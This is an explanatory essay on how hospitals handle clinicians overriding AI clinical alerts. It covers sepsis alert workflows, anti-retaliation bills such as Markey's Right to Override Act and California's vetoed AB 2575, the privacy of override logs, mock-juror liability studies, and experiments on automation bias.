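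Some hospitals send every alert to a doctor. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), an instruction for ward nurses, requires the nurse to notify the provider "to receive direction on patient care" and to document the notification. Its alert follows fixed criteria, but a hospital could apply the same rule to AI. The rule prevents a nurse from dismissing a true alert alone, but it takes up the doctor's time. In the example above, the doctor would receive 135 calls, 95 of them about patients without sepsis.

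The San Diego hospitals let nurses decide whether to escalate. Boussina and colleagues explained that emergency physicians may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and might miss an alert that appears only when they open a chart, whereas nurses open charts often. Nurses answered about 55% of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. After the hospitals introduced the alerts, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with an expected 11.4%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the researchers did not measure harm to patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

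Their data also suggest that wrongly rejecting an alert can delay treatment. Among patients who did have sepsis, antibiotics came later when the nurse had answered "No Infection Suspected". For an 80-year-old man with given levels of illness, the researchers' model predicted 14.5 hours from arrival to antibiotics after that answer, compared with 7.7 hours if the nurse had said she would notify a doctor. Part of the gap may be because those patients looked less ill. Even so, someone should reassess the patient after a nurse declines an alert, and a timed recheck does this without requiring her to get permission before declining.

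Markey's bill has the same scope-of-practice limit as AB 1979. In a sepsis case, a nurse could therefore decline the parts of the protocol she is licensed to judge, but decisions about antibiotics would remain with clinicians who can prescribe them.

### Speed and prior approval

The strictest form of prior approval is a hard stop, a computer block that prevents an order from going ahead until someone else releases it. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a "nearly hard stop" for patients prescribed both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Together, the two drugs raise the risk of bleeding. Almost 2,000 clinicians received either the usual safeguards or the nearly hard stop. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the nearly hard stop blocked the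 order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* explains that the method was a call to the pharmacy.

The block changed what clinicians prescribed. After 57.2% of the alerts in the group with the block, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the block had needed one of the drugs and received it late. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

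Accounts of the harm conflict. Penn Medicine reported that the delays harmed none of the four patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". Four cases are too few to estimate how often serious harm would follow, but a three-day wait for a needed drug is dangerous enough to justify stopping the trial. The same board had at first refused to approve the trial because it considered the block so obviously effective that a control group would be unethical.

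The drug pair was a good candidate for a block because its interaction was, in Strom's words, "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". Even so, about 300 patients a year at two of the university's hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. Blocking is much harder to justify when seven in ten alerts are false.

An approval rule also determines what happens to the patient during the wait. With Strom's block, the patient went without the drug. Under a sepsis protocol, the nurse may have to start treatment unless a doctor tells her not to. The hospital should choose whichever default does less harm if the doctor takes an hour to answer. Drawing blood usually does little harm, but giving large volumes of fluid to a patient whose kidneys have failed may do serious harm.

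For most alerts, a clinician's override should take effect at once, with a notice to the responsible doctor, who can reverse it. Prior approval makes sense where a wrong override could cause irreversible harm before anyone noticed. In those cases, the hospital needs a deadline for answering the approval request and a second person to call if no answer comes. Markey's bill requires employers to allow overrides "in a timely manner", but it sets no time limit.

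### What reason to record

When clinicians record their reasons for an override, the next clinician can see why the patient did not get the recommended treatment. The hospital can also use these reasons to find where the software fails. If nurses on the leukaemia ward keep declining sepsis alerts because of their patients' blood counts, the hospital should examine how the model performs there.

However, recorded reasons are often uninformative. In the drug-alert studies, the most common were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before", and some systems let clinicians select "other" without an explanation. Clinicians may choose these reasons because they are true or because they are the quickest way to clear the screen.

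Asking for longer explanations could make matters worse. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) writes that clinicians must check the data behind a risk score, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even when their own assessment is already clear. She reports that clinicians in some organisations feel they have to explain themselves more when they ignore the AI than when they follow it. Following it can then seem safer, whatever they think of the recommendation. Modi's article draws on other people's research and does not establish how widespread this is, but the incentive is easy to see. If rejecting an alert takes two minutes of typing and accepting it takes one click, staff would spend more than three hours rejecting the 95 false alerts in the earlier example.

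A more accurate model may not remove this burden. Modi cites work by McDonald and colleagues, who found that clinicians who received more frequent alerts reported more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026) reports a related complaint from staff in a cardiac intensive care unit. Alerts often blocked their work until they clicked, and one clinician estimated that at least 99% were unhelpful.

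Rejecting an alert should take as little effort as accepting it. The San Diego nurses chose from a short list that included "No Infection Suspected" and "Sepsis Treatment/Workup in Progress". Such a list, with optional free text, is enough for most alerts. The hospital can ask for a fuller note when declining a recommendation carries a serious risk, but it should then ask the same of clinicians who follow an equally risky one. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that an override in the record may reflect a duplicate message or a known exception, so it is not in itself a sign of inattention or unsafe care.

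### When nurse and doctor disagree

Adam Hart, an experienced nurse in Nevada, refused to give a patient fluids after a sepsis alert. He told Scientific American that an elderly woman had arrived at St. Rose Dominican Hospital with dangerously low blood pressure, and that the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to start the fluids the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse still told him to go ahead because of the alert. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

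The hospital would not discuss the case but said it views AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. By Hart's account, the dispute ended well because a doctor happened to be within earshot, not because of that principle. A hospital cannot rely on a doctor happening to overhear.

The usual answer is that the doctor decides, since doctors order the treatment and answer for it. But the nurse may have seen something the doctor has not. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, advises believing the nurse when the two disagree, although he was talking about whom to consult when building AI tools, not about who should control treatment. *Detecting sepsis* found that nurses suspected infection earlier than other clinicians in patients who later moved to intensive care. This gives some support for acting on a nurse's worry, but it does not show that nurses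 are equally reliable when they dismiss an alert.

Under a workable rule, either of them can call in a third clinician, and nobody has to carry out a disputed treatment before that person arrives unless delay is the greater danger. Oregon's OHSU Hospital planned to test a version of this in a randomised trial of 3,700 patients, due to start on October 1, 2026. Tundra Space's *Hospital-Onset Sepsis Systematic Detection and Structured Interventions*, a trial listing, sets out the steps. When a patient's sepsis score crosses a threshold, the nurse receives an alert and can either call a critical care team or decline and give a reason. If the nurse does not respond in time, the software pages the team. The team can order treatment directly, but the patient's regular doctors keep clinical authority.

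The software will also order two blood tests automatically, and it is unclear whether declining the alert cancels them. The researchers plan to measure unnecessary antibiotic use, which should help show how much harm false alerts cause.

Earlier results suggest that the human response matters as much as the alert. The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* (2026) covers a study by Gallo and colleagues in which an alert about a deteriorating patient triggered a short meeting between nurse and doctor. Escalations in care fell by 10.4 percentage points among patients whose scores were near the threshold. In a randomised study by Scott and colleagues, visible alerts about septic shock made almost no difference to early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%). The two studies dealt with different conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

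### One alert at 3 a.m.

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman with heart failure had a hip operation two days ago. At 3 a.m. her heart is racing and her temperature is slightly raised, and the software issues a sepsis alert. Her nurse knows that the patient missed her last dose of painkillers and has just struggled back from the bathroom.

In a badly designed system, the alert shows only "high risk" and locks the chart. The nurse can start the protocol or request a doctor's permission to override the alert. She pages the doctor, who is dealing with a cardiac arrest on another floor. At 3:20 the charge nurse sees on her dashboard that the protocol is overdue and tells the nurse to begin, so the nurse starts the fluids. When the doctor calls back at 3:50, the patient is struggling to breathe, and the log records that the nurse accepted the alert.

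In a better system, the alert lists the readings that raised the score. The nurse examines the patient and gives her the painkiller the doctor has already prescribed. At 3:06 the nurse selects "other explanation likely", declines the fluids and keeps the blood test. Her decision takes effect immediately, and the doctor receives a notice and can reverse it. The software reminds her to check the patient again at 3:35. If the patient's heart rate has settled and the test is normal, the nurse closes the alert with one click. Otherwise she calls the critical care team, which comes even if the doctor is still busy. If she had been with another patient and had not answered the alert, the software would have paged the team at 3:10.

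The better system requires the hospital to run a blood test that may prove unnecessary and to keep a team working at night. If the nurse is wrong about the painkillers, she has a good chance of finding out at 3:35, when the patient can still get antibiotics early.

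## Protecting clinicians who override, and those who follow

The nurse who declined the fluids at 3 a.m. may have to explain her decision later that morning. If her manager keeps a list of staff who went against the sepsis protocol, and being on it counts against her, her colleagues will start accepting alerts they don't believe, however well the hospital has designed the screen.

### What an override can cost

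An employer can penalise an override without dismissing the clinician. A manager can give a nurse more night shifts or a doctor a poor evaluation. A hospital can also withdraw admitting privileges, which allow a self-employed surgeon to treat her patients there. These penalties are hard to challenge because a manager can almost always give another reason for them.

Scoring clinicians on compliance does harm even if nobody intends to punish them. Suppose a hospital expects its nurses to follow 80% of sepsis alerts. The model in the earlier example raised 135 alerts, of which 40 were true. To meet the target, the nurses would have to follow at least 108 alerts, including at least 68 false ones. Nurses who made no mistakes would follow only the 40 true alerts, about 30%, and fall far short of the target.

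There is little evidence on how often hospitals punish overrides. Most of it comes from unions and politicians, and UC Davis disputed the best-known account, Melissa Beebe's. Liz Ortega, the California Assembly member who wrote AB 2575, said employers pressure health workers to defer to AI systems that may be opaque or wrong. Her statement, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), includes no figures. Even if punishment is rare, fear of it can still change behaviour, because one suspension that everyone on the ward hears about may deter others from overriding.

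Some health care employers use software to judge their staff. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, has a hoarse voice and has struggled because of it with a system that scores her empathy. Her case doesn't involve overrides, but an employer could score clinicians' compliance with alerts in much the same way.

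California's SB 947, which takes effect on July 1, 2027, bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. According to Holland & Knight, a person must back up the decision with other evidence, such as the employee's work or a supervisor's review. A hospital could not suspend a nurse just because a dashboard ranked her compliance low, but it might be able to if her supervisor's review also found low compliance, even if the supervisor had looked at the dashboard first.

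A harmed patient can also sue a doctor for rejecting good advice or for following bad advice, and a promise from the employer does not prevent either lawsuit.

### The federal Right to Override Act

Senator Markey's Right to Override Act (S. 2997) would create a nationwide ban on retaliation for overrides. He introduced it with Senator Richard Blumenthal on October 9, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It has not become law and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

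The text from the U.S. Congress defines an adverse employment action broadly. The definition includes dismissal, suspension, demotion, a more burdensome schedule, a missed promotion, a refused pay rise and a bad performance review. It also includes the loss of admitting privileges, so it would protect self-employed surgeons too. A catch-all provision covers any other action or inaction that leaves the clinician materially worse off.

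Employers would have to adopt and follow a policy that lets clinicians override the software when, in their own judgment at the time, doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Employers would also have to tell staff that the software is in use and that staff may override it. Training would have to cover when and how to override the software, and its limitations and possible biases.

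The bill's joint committee of managers and non-managers would have to include any union that represents the clinicians. The committee would advise on the override policy, review how it works in practice and report its findings. The employer would have to consider the findings but could decline to act on them.

The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the rules on policy, training and the committee. The Department of Labor would handle retaliation, with fines of up to $76,987 per violation and up to $769,870 for repeat violations. Clinicians could also sue their employers for up to three times their losses. A court could add $5,000 to $20,000 for each adverse action, or $10,000 to $100,000 for retaliation against someone who had complained or used a right under the Act. An employment contract that requires private arbitration could not block such a suit.

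The rule on proof might matter more than the fines. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill adopts the burdens of proof from a federal law that protects airline whistleblowers. The worker must show that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A hospital that punished a nurse partly for her override and partly for something minor would have trouble proving that.

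The Act would give clinicians no defence to patients' malpractice and negligence claims over an override, which it expressly preserves. It would also do little for clinicians who follow the software, because its ban on adverse action covers only those who override. A hospital that bought a faulty dosing tool could still discipline a nurse who trusted it.

### California's AB 2575

AB 2575 would have protected clinicians who followed the software as well as those who overrode it. Ortega introduced it on February 20, 2026, and the California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions co-sponsored it.

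The April 9 version had the most ambitious protections. It would have barred retaliation against a worker who overrode the "technology" because the worker judged that doing so was appropriate for the patient. It would also have protected a worker who complied with technology that the employer had provided or approved. Employers could not have used technology to "replace or limit" professional judgment in patient care, and both patients and staff would have received detailed information about each tool.

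According to staff at the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, the board's policy committee raised a concern about that version at an April 17 meeting. The anti-retaliation wording, it said, might go too far by shielding employees from professional accountability and placing all of it on the employer. The committee decided not to recommend a position.

Ortega accepted amendments that took effect on April 23. They removed the ban on replacing judgment, the disclosures to patients and a statement that workers should not suffer for relying on approved technology in good faith. The amended text would have barred employers only from retaliating "based solely on" a worker's override of, or reliance on, the software's output. Under a new clause, workers would still have had a duty to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice and exercise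 independent judgment.

The amendments also changed what hospitals had to tell staff about their right to override. The notice had originally allowed a worker to override when it was appropriate for the patient, but the amended wording required the override to be "necessary" to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. A doctor who overrides the software because she prefers another acceptable antibiotic would pass the first test but might fail the second, since the software's choice would also have met the standard of care. The ban on retaliation did not include the stricter wording, so staff could have had more protection than the notice described.

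The word "solely" seriously weakens the protection. Suppose a nurse rejects an alert and records her reason 34 minutes later, and the hospital suspends her for late charting. If the hospital has never suspended anyone else for late charting, that reason is probably a pretext, but the hospital can still argue that the override was not its only reason. Under the federal bill's rule on proof, the nurse would only need to show that the override contributed to the suspension.

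However, the hospital needs to be able to act when an override is bad care. If it disciplines a doctor for ignoring an alert without examining the patient, it is punishing the missing examination as well as the override. The word "solely" permits this, but it also lets an employer punish an override by citing some other fault as a pretext.

#### Blaming the clinician for not overriding

AB 2575 would also have banned a defense that clinical software companies, and the hospitals that use their software, can try when they are sued. The defense is that the clinician's failure to override was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the defendant's own mistake and the patient's injury. If a court accepts this argument, the patient cannot recover anything from that defendant.

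California already bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still claim that the doctor should have caught the mistake.

The ban would still have let defendants dispute what caused the injury or ask the jury to put part of the fault on the clinician. If a dosing tool proposed ten times the right dose and a doctor signed the order, the maker could have argued that the doctor was 30% to blame, but not that her signature freed it of all blame.

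The ban might also have changed less than either side expected. Someone else's later mistake generally relieves a company of responsibility only if that mistake was not reasonably foreseeable, and sellers of decision support can foresee that busy clinicians will sometimes miss the software's errors. A court could therefore reject the defence without AB 2575, although patients would have to argue the point case by case.

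None of this would have given clinicians immunity. Ortega's fact sheet, which the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences quotes, said health care workers should not be liable for AI errors when they use their professional judgment to follow or override a tool. Under the April 23 text, however, a patient could still have sued the doctor. The text's main effect on liability would have been to keep the tool's maker and the hospital as defendants along with the doctor.

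### The case against the bill, and the veto

National Nurses United argued that AB 2575 would let health care workers override unsafe or inappropriate AI outputs without fear of retaliation, and would make it harder for developers and hospitals to evade accountability. The California Nurses Association told legislators that state law had few standards to protect professional judgment when these tools contribute to harm. These concerns are a good reason to want a rule, since a clinician who can lose shifts for disagreeing with an AI output has less independence than AB 1979 seems to promise. But they leave open how an employer should deal with a clinician who disagrees carelessly.

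Hospitals focused on that problem. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to the Senate from a coalition that also represented physicians and health plans, warned that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority to override" without review or supervision. It also said hospitals could face liability for responding to a clinician's error with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's care. The association later summarised the bill as a ban on adverse action "even when a patient is harmed".

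If the bill kept the April wording, the letter exaggerates, because the bill left in place the duty to meet the standard of care, and a hospital could have disciplined someone for failing to meet it. The coalition had a better argument about the burden of a dispute. A hospital could be right that an override was dangerous and still have to defend itself before a state agency, and some managers would probably ignore poor care to avoid that. The reference to harmed patients is weaker, since a patient can come to harm after a sensible decision.

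The California Medical Association and the state's societies of radiologists and pathologists opposed the bill too, even though doctors were among the people it would have protected. One likely reason is that many doctors run their own practices, so they would have faced retaliation complaints as employers and lost a defence in court as deployers. The coalition also objected to the paperwork. Hospitals and practices would have had to describe each tool to staff 90 days before first using it and send out an updated inventory every year. Opponents feared that these requirements would cover basic medication alerts that had worked for years.

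The bill reached both chambers' floors on August 31, according to CalMatters, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 30. He gave two reasons. One was that the Labor Commissioner, who would have handled complaints, would have had to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise (Azra Bihorac, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, Nonalgorithmic, 2026). The other was that the "solely based on" test was impractical, according to Holland & Knight, who add that Newsom praised the bill's goals and urged legislators to return to the subject.

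Newsom's objection about expertise has merit. Deciding whether a hospital punished a doctor for her override or for poor care requires knowing whether the care was poor. The Labor Commissioner's staff deal mostly with wages and working conditions and are badly placed to judge whether a patient with heart failure should have been given fluids.

But the objection is a better argument for dividing the work than for having no protection. The relevant licensing board, or an independent clinical panel, could decide whether the override met the standard of care. The Labor Commissioner could then determine why the employer acted, for example by checking whether it had punished others for the same lapse. This would take longer and cost more, and the clinicians on the panel would need to come from outside the hospital.

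Nonalgorithmic points out that Newsom did not discuss the ban on the superseding-cause defence, so his view of it is unknown. Makers and hospitals can still raise that defence.

### A good override with a bad outcome, and the reverse

Any protection for overrides has to depend on whether the decision was reasonable, not on how it turned out. Two hypothetical cases show how the bills would have applied to such decisions.

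In the first, software flags a possible clot in a man with a swollen leg and recommends a blood thinner. He told his doctor an hour ago that another hospital treated him for a bleeding ulcer last week, but those records have not arrived, so the software's recommendation does not account for the ulcer. A blood thinner could make him bleed again. The doctor rejects the recommendation, orders an urgent scan, asks the nurse to check him every fifteen minutes and records the ulcer as her reason. Forty minutes later, before the scan, a clot reaches his lungs and he dies.

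The software was right about the clot, and following it might have saved him. But the doctor could not have known that when she decided, and another patient with the same history might have bled to death on the drug. She examined him, weighed the risk of bleeding and arranged a quick way to find out whether she was wrong. A hospital that punished her because he died would teach her colleagues to follow the software even when they have information it lacks.

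The federal bill would have protected her from her employer, because she judged the override appropriate for the patient. California's protection would have been less certain, because the hospital could have said that it disciplined her for not getting the scan sooner, and the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide whether forty minutes was too long. Under either bill, the man's family could still have sued her.

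In the second case, a doctor reaches the end of a long shift with twelve unanswered sepsis alerts. He dismisses all of them without opening a chart. None of the twelve patients turns out to have sepsis, and nobody complains.

He was somewhat lucky. About 70% of the alerts in the earlier example were false, so a doctor who dismissed every one unread would be right about 70% of the time but would miss every patient with sepsis whom the software had caught. The chance of twelve false alerts in a row is only about 1.5%, but the chance of three in a row is about a third. A hospital that reviews decisions only after a patient has come to harm could go months without reviewing his.

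Neither bill needed to protect him. The federal bill covers an override that is appropriate "in the judgment of the health care professional", and he made no judgment about any of the twelve patients. Under AB 2575, the hospital could have disciplined him for failing to assess them, which would be just as serious a lapse without the software.

Proof would be difficult, because he can say he remembered the patients from his rounds. The federal test makes it harder, since it depends on what the clinician believed and does not expressly require that belief to be reasonable. An honest but badly mistaken doctor could therefore pass it, and the hospital would have to show that it was punishing something other than the override.

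A fairer test is whether the clinician took the steps a competent colleague would have taken with the same information and time. Reviewers should first write down what was known when the decision was made and, if possible, judge the decision before they learn what happened to the patient. They should also ask whether they would have objected to the same lack of care in someone who agreed with the software. If a second doctor had accepted all twelve alerts unread, twelve patients would have had needless blood tests, and some might have had needless antibiotics or fluids. He would have been just as careless, but most hospitals would be less likely to notice.

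The same test can protect a clinician who follows a bad recommendation. A nurse who checks the patient's weight and kidney function, then gives the dose that an approved tool proposed, has acted reasonably even if a hidden software fault made the dose too high. But relying on the tool would not excuse her for giving a child a plainly impossible dose. AB 2575 reached a similar position in April, when it covered "reliance" but kept the duty to meet the standard of care.

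### Who may see the override record

The software's log can show which clinicians followed its advice and which overrode it. This is the easiest way to catch a careless doctor, because the log would show, for example, that he dismissed twelve alerts without opening a chart. But a manager could use the same log to harass a nurse who has good reasons to disagree with a sepsis model. Hospitals therefore have to decide who may see override data.

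The federal bill would require employers to prohibit the sharing of override data about any individual clinician, or about a group small enough for its members to be identified. Override data includes records of clinicians following the AI's output as well as rejecting it, along with metadata and audit logs. The two exceptions allow the employer to tell a patient about a decision in that patient's care, and allow the data to be shared in a civil, criminal or administrative case involving malpractice, negligence or a breach of any law.

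Under the bill's exceptions, the family's lawyer in the blood clot case could obtain the doctor's override record, but a peer review committee trying to learn from the death might not be able to, because internal peer review is probably not an "administrative action". The bill also has no exception for treatment. Read literally, it would treat a note that the night nurse declined the fluids as override data about a named person, and so keep it from the day nurse, who needs to read it. Markey surely did not mean to hide a patient's chart from the people treating him. Regulations could fix this, but putting a treatment exception in the bill would be safer.

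The bill also leaves unclear what counts as "sharing" within one hospital. It does not ban collecting the data, and it allows employers to review their AI's performance outcomes. An analyst could presumably study the log, but might not be allowed to show a ward manager which nurses had rejected the most alerts. Since the rule is meant to prevent retaliation, a cautious hospital would assume that this is prohibited.

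Complete secrecy would make faulty tools harder to find, because the hospital could miss a pattern like the leukaemia ward's frequent rejections of sepsis alerts. Markey's bill requires employers to review feedback about wrong or biased outputs that clinicians frequently have to override.

For this purpose the hospital doesn't need names. It can pool the data by tool, ward and type of alert, and publish a figure only when it covers enough clinicians. Ten might be a reasonable minimum, although no number is safe everywhere. If a ward has two nurses on at night, a monthly figure for night shifts would expose them, so the hospital should combine several months or wards. A small clinic may have too few staff to publish anything, and could instead send its data to the developer or to a group of clinics that pool their records.

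Pooling override data is a much better way to find bad tools than to find careless clinicians. Suppose twenty nurses each receive 50 alerts. Nineteen reject 60% of theirs, and one rejects all 50 without reading them. The pooled override rate is 62%, too close to 60% for anyone to notice.

The hospital can find that nurse by reviewing patients' cases instead of ranking staff by how often they follow alerts. Each month, clinical reviewers could examine every case in which a patient with sepsis received antibiotics late, along with a random sample of ordinary cases. The sample should include both alerts that clinicians followed and alerts they rejected. The reviewers would judge the care, treating any override as one fact among others. The random cases give the hospital a chance of finding a careless doctor whose patients have so far been treated on time.

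The individual log can stay with someone outside the clinicians' line of management, such as a patient-safety officer. The officer would release a name only to the reviewers, and only for a reason that the hospital and staff had agreed in advance. A joint committee like the one in Markey's bill could decide those reasons and check how often the officer had used them. Managers would see pooled figures and the reviewers' conclusions, but no ranking of clinicians.

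Staff would still have to trust the safety officer, and a hospital that wanted to retaliate could ignore its own rules. The ban on sharing in S. 2997 might prohibit even this limited release of names. An amendment could allow the release for confidential quality review but forbid the use of raw override rates in pay, scheduling or discipline.

### What mock jurors decide

A clinician who trusts her hospital may still worry about a jury. Researchers have asked ordinary people to judge doctors who use AI in short invented cases.

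In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran an online experiment with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a case in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, and participants judged the doctor's liability.

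When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were better protected from liability than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. This was surprising because legal scholars had argued that following unusual advice from an AI would increase a doctor's risk of liability.

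In the first finding, a doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give standard care necessarily gave non-standard care. Participants may have objected to that care rather than to the rejection of the advice, so the finding does not prove that jurors punish doctors for disobeying AI. The doctor in the blood-clot case would be in a difficult position under either explanation, because she departed from the software's advice and perhaps from the usual treatment.

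In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a case about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions, an AI tool had found the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. In others, the AI had missed it too, or the radiologist had not used AI.

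When the AI had caught the brain bleed, about 73% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 56% when there was no AI and 50% when the AI had also missed it. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79%, 65% and 64%. Participants were therefore considerably more likely to side against a radiologist who wrongly overrode the AI than against one who had worked alone. It helped the radiologist little, if at all, when the AI had missed the same abnormality, since the differences from the no-AI versions were small enough to be due to chance.

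These results give doctors a reason to follow the software even when they doubt it. A doctor who correctly rejects a false alarm will rarely be sued, because the patient has no injury to sue over. The overrides that reach court are mostly those that ended badly, and the AI's correct warning will be in the record. Following every alert may feel safer to the doctor, but it puts patients through extra scans and treatment.

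Neither experiment can predict how a real court would decide. Participants read a short summary alone. They heard no expert testimony on the standard of care, no arguments from opposing lawyers and no instructions from a judge, and they did not have to reach a verdict with other jurors. Many malpractice claims are also settled or dropped before trial. The 73% is therefore not an estimate of how often patients would win. The comparisons between versions are more reliable because the researchers assigned participants to them at random, but a trial could make those differences larger or smaller. The results for radiologists also may not apply to a nurse who declines a sepsis alert.

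Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI was wrong, which tended to make them more sympathetic to the radiologist. A doctor who overrode an alert would have a stronger defence if her lawyer could show that seven in ten alerts of that kind were false. The hospital could supply that figure only if it had checked a sample of alerts, including ones nobody rejected, against what later happened to the patients.

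## How often clinicians catch a wrong recommendation

The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians reject. A hospital can learn how often its software is wrong by checking a sample of alerts against what later happened to the patients, but this doesn't show how often clinicians notice the errors. The hospital can't get the detection rate from its override log either, because the log records accepted diagnoses the same way whether they are right or wrong.

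To measure how often clinicians catch wrong recommendations, researchers give them cases with known answers, deliberately make some of the software's advice wrong, and count how often the clinicians follow the wrong advice. Clinicians usually miss a large share of the errors, though how large depends heavily on how the researchers count.

### Planted errors

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and diagnostic reasoning, reports that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

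Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. The wrong advice probably didn't cause all of the drop in accuracy, since correct suggestions may have raised scores on the other mammograms. The experience groups were also small, with 27 readers divided among them.

An obvious remedy is to teach doctors how AI fails. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The course included practice in evaluating the models' output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual reference sources. For half of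 the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle errors that a trained doctor should still be able to identify.

Doctors offered error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors offered flawed ones. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

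The averages probably understate the effect of a bad suggestion, because they cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the overall gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the three with errors.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not of AI in particular. A misleading note from a senior colleague might have had the same effect, and no group in the trial received one.

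Four groups would settle whether the drop in doctors' scores reflects automation bias. Two would get correct suggestions and two would get flawed ones. In each pair, the researchers would credit the same text to ChatGPT for one group and to an experienced colleague for the other. If the flawed text lowered doctors' scores by 14 points under either name, there would be no sign of a bias specific to automation. If it lowered them by 14 points under ChatGPT's name and 6 under the colleague's, the 8-point difference would be automation bias. A fifth group with no suggestions would show whether doctors do worse with flawed advice than alone. The doctors in the trial's control group had correct advice, so their 84.9% may be higher than they would have scored unaided.

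The objection is sound, but it changes how a hospital should respond more than it changes the danger, since the patient gets the wrong diagnosis either way. If doctors believe any well-written suggestion, a warning that it came from AI will not help much. Software can also repeat the same mistake with every similar patient, which a single misguided colleague cannot.

### When outcomes contradict the software

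The doctors in these experiments looked at each case once. In practice, doctors see what happens to their patients, so they should be able to notice when a tool keeps making mistakes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments. Each doctor treated 60 fictional patients, one after another, for a fictional disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

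In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. So 44% of the patients with the unfavourable label went without a drug that would have more than tripled their chance of recovery.

Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The right answer for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. The doctors gave it 69.5 for the patients with the favourable label and 51 for the rest.

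The doctors' treatment choices made the labels look true. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because fewer of the others got the drug. To notice the error, a doctor had to compare recoveries just among the patients who had received the drug, which is hard to do in one's head.

The second experiment, with 118 other doctors, used a drug that had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

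The doctors had some excuse for believing the labels. In the first experiment, a typical participant treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, and a 15-point gap in recovery could easily arise by chance with so few patients. Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring to a classification may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease and hasn't been told that the tool is experimental. That excuse is weaker in the second experiment, where doctors still rated a useless drug as moderately effective after seeing untreated patients recover just as often.

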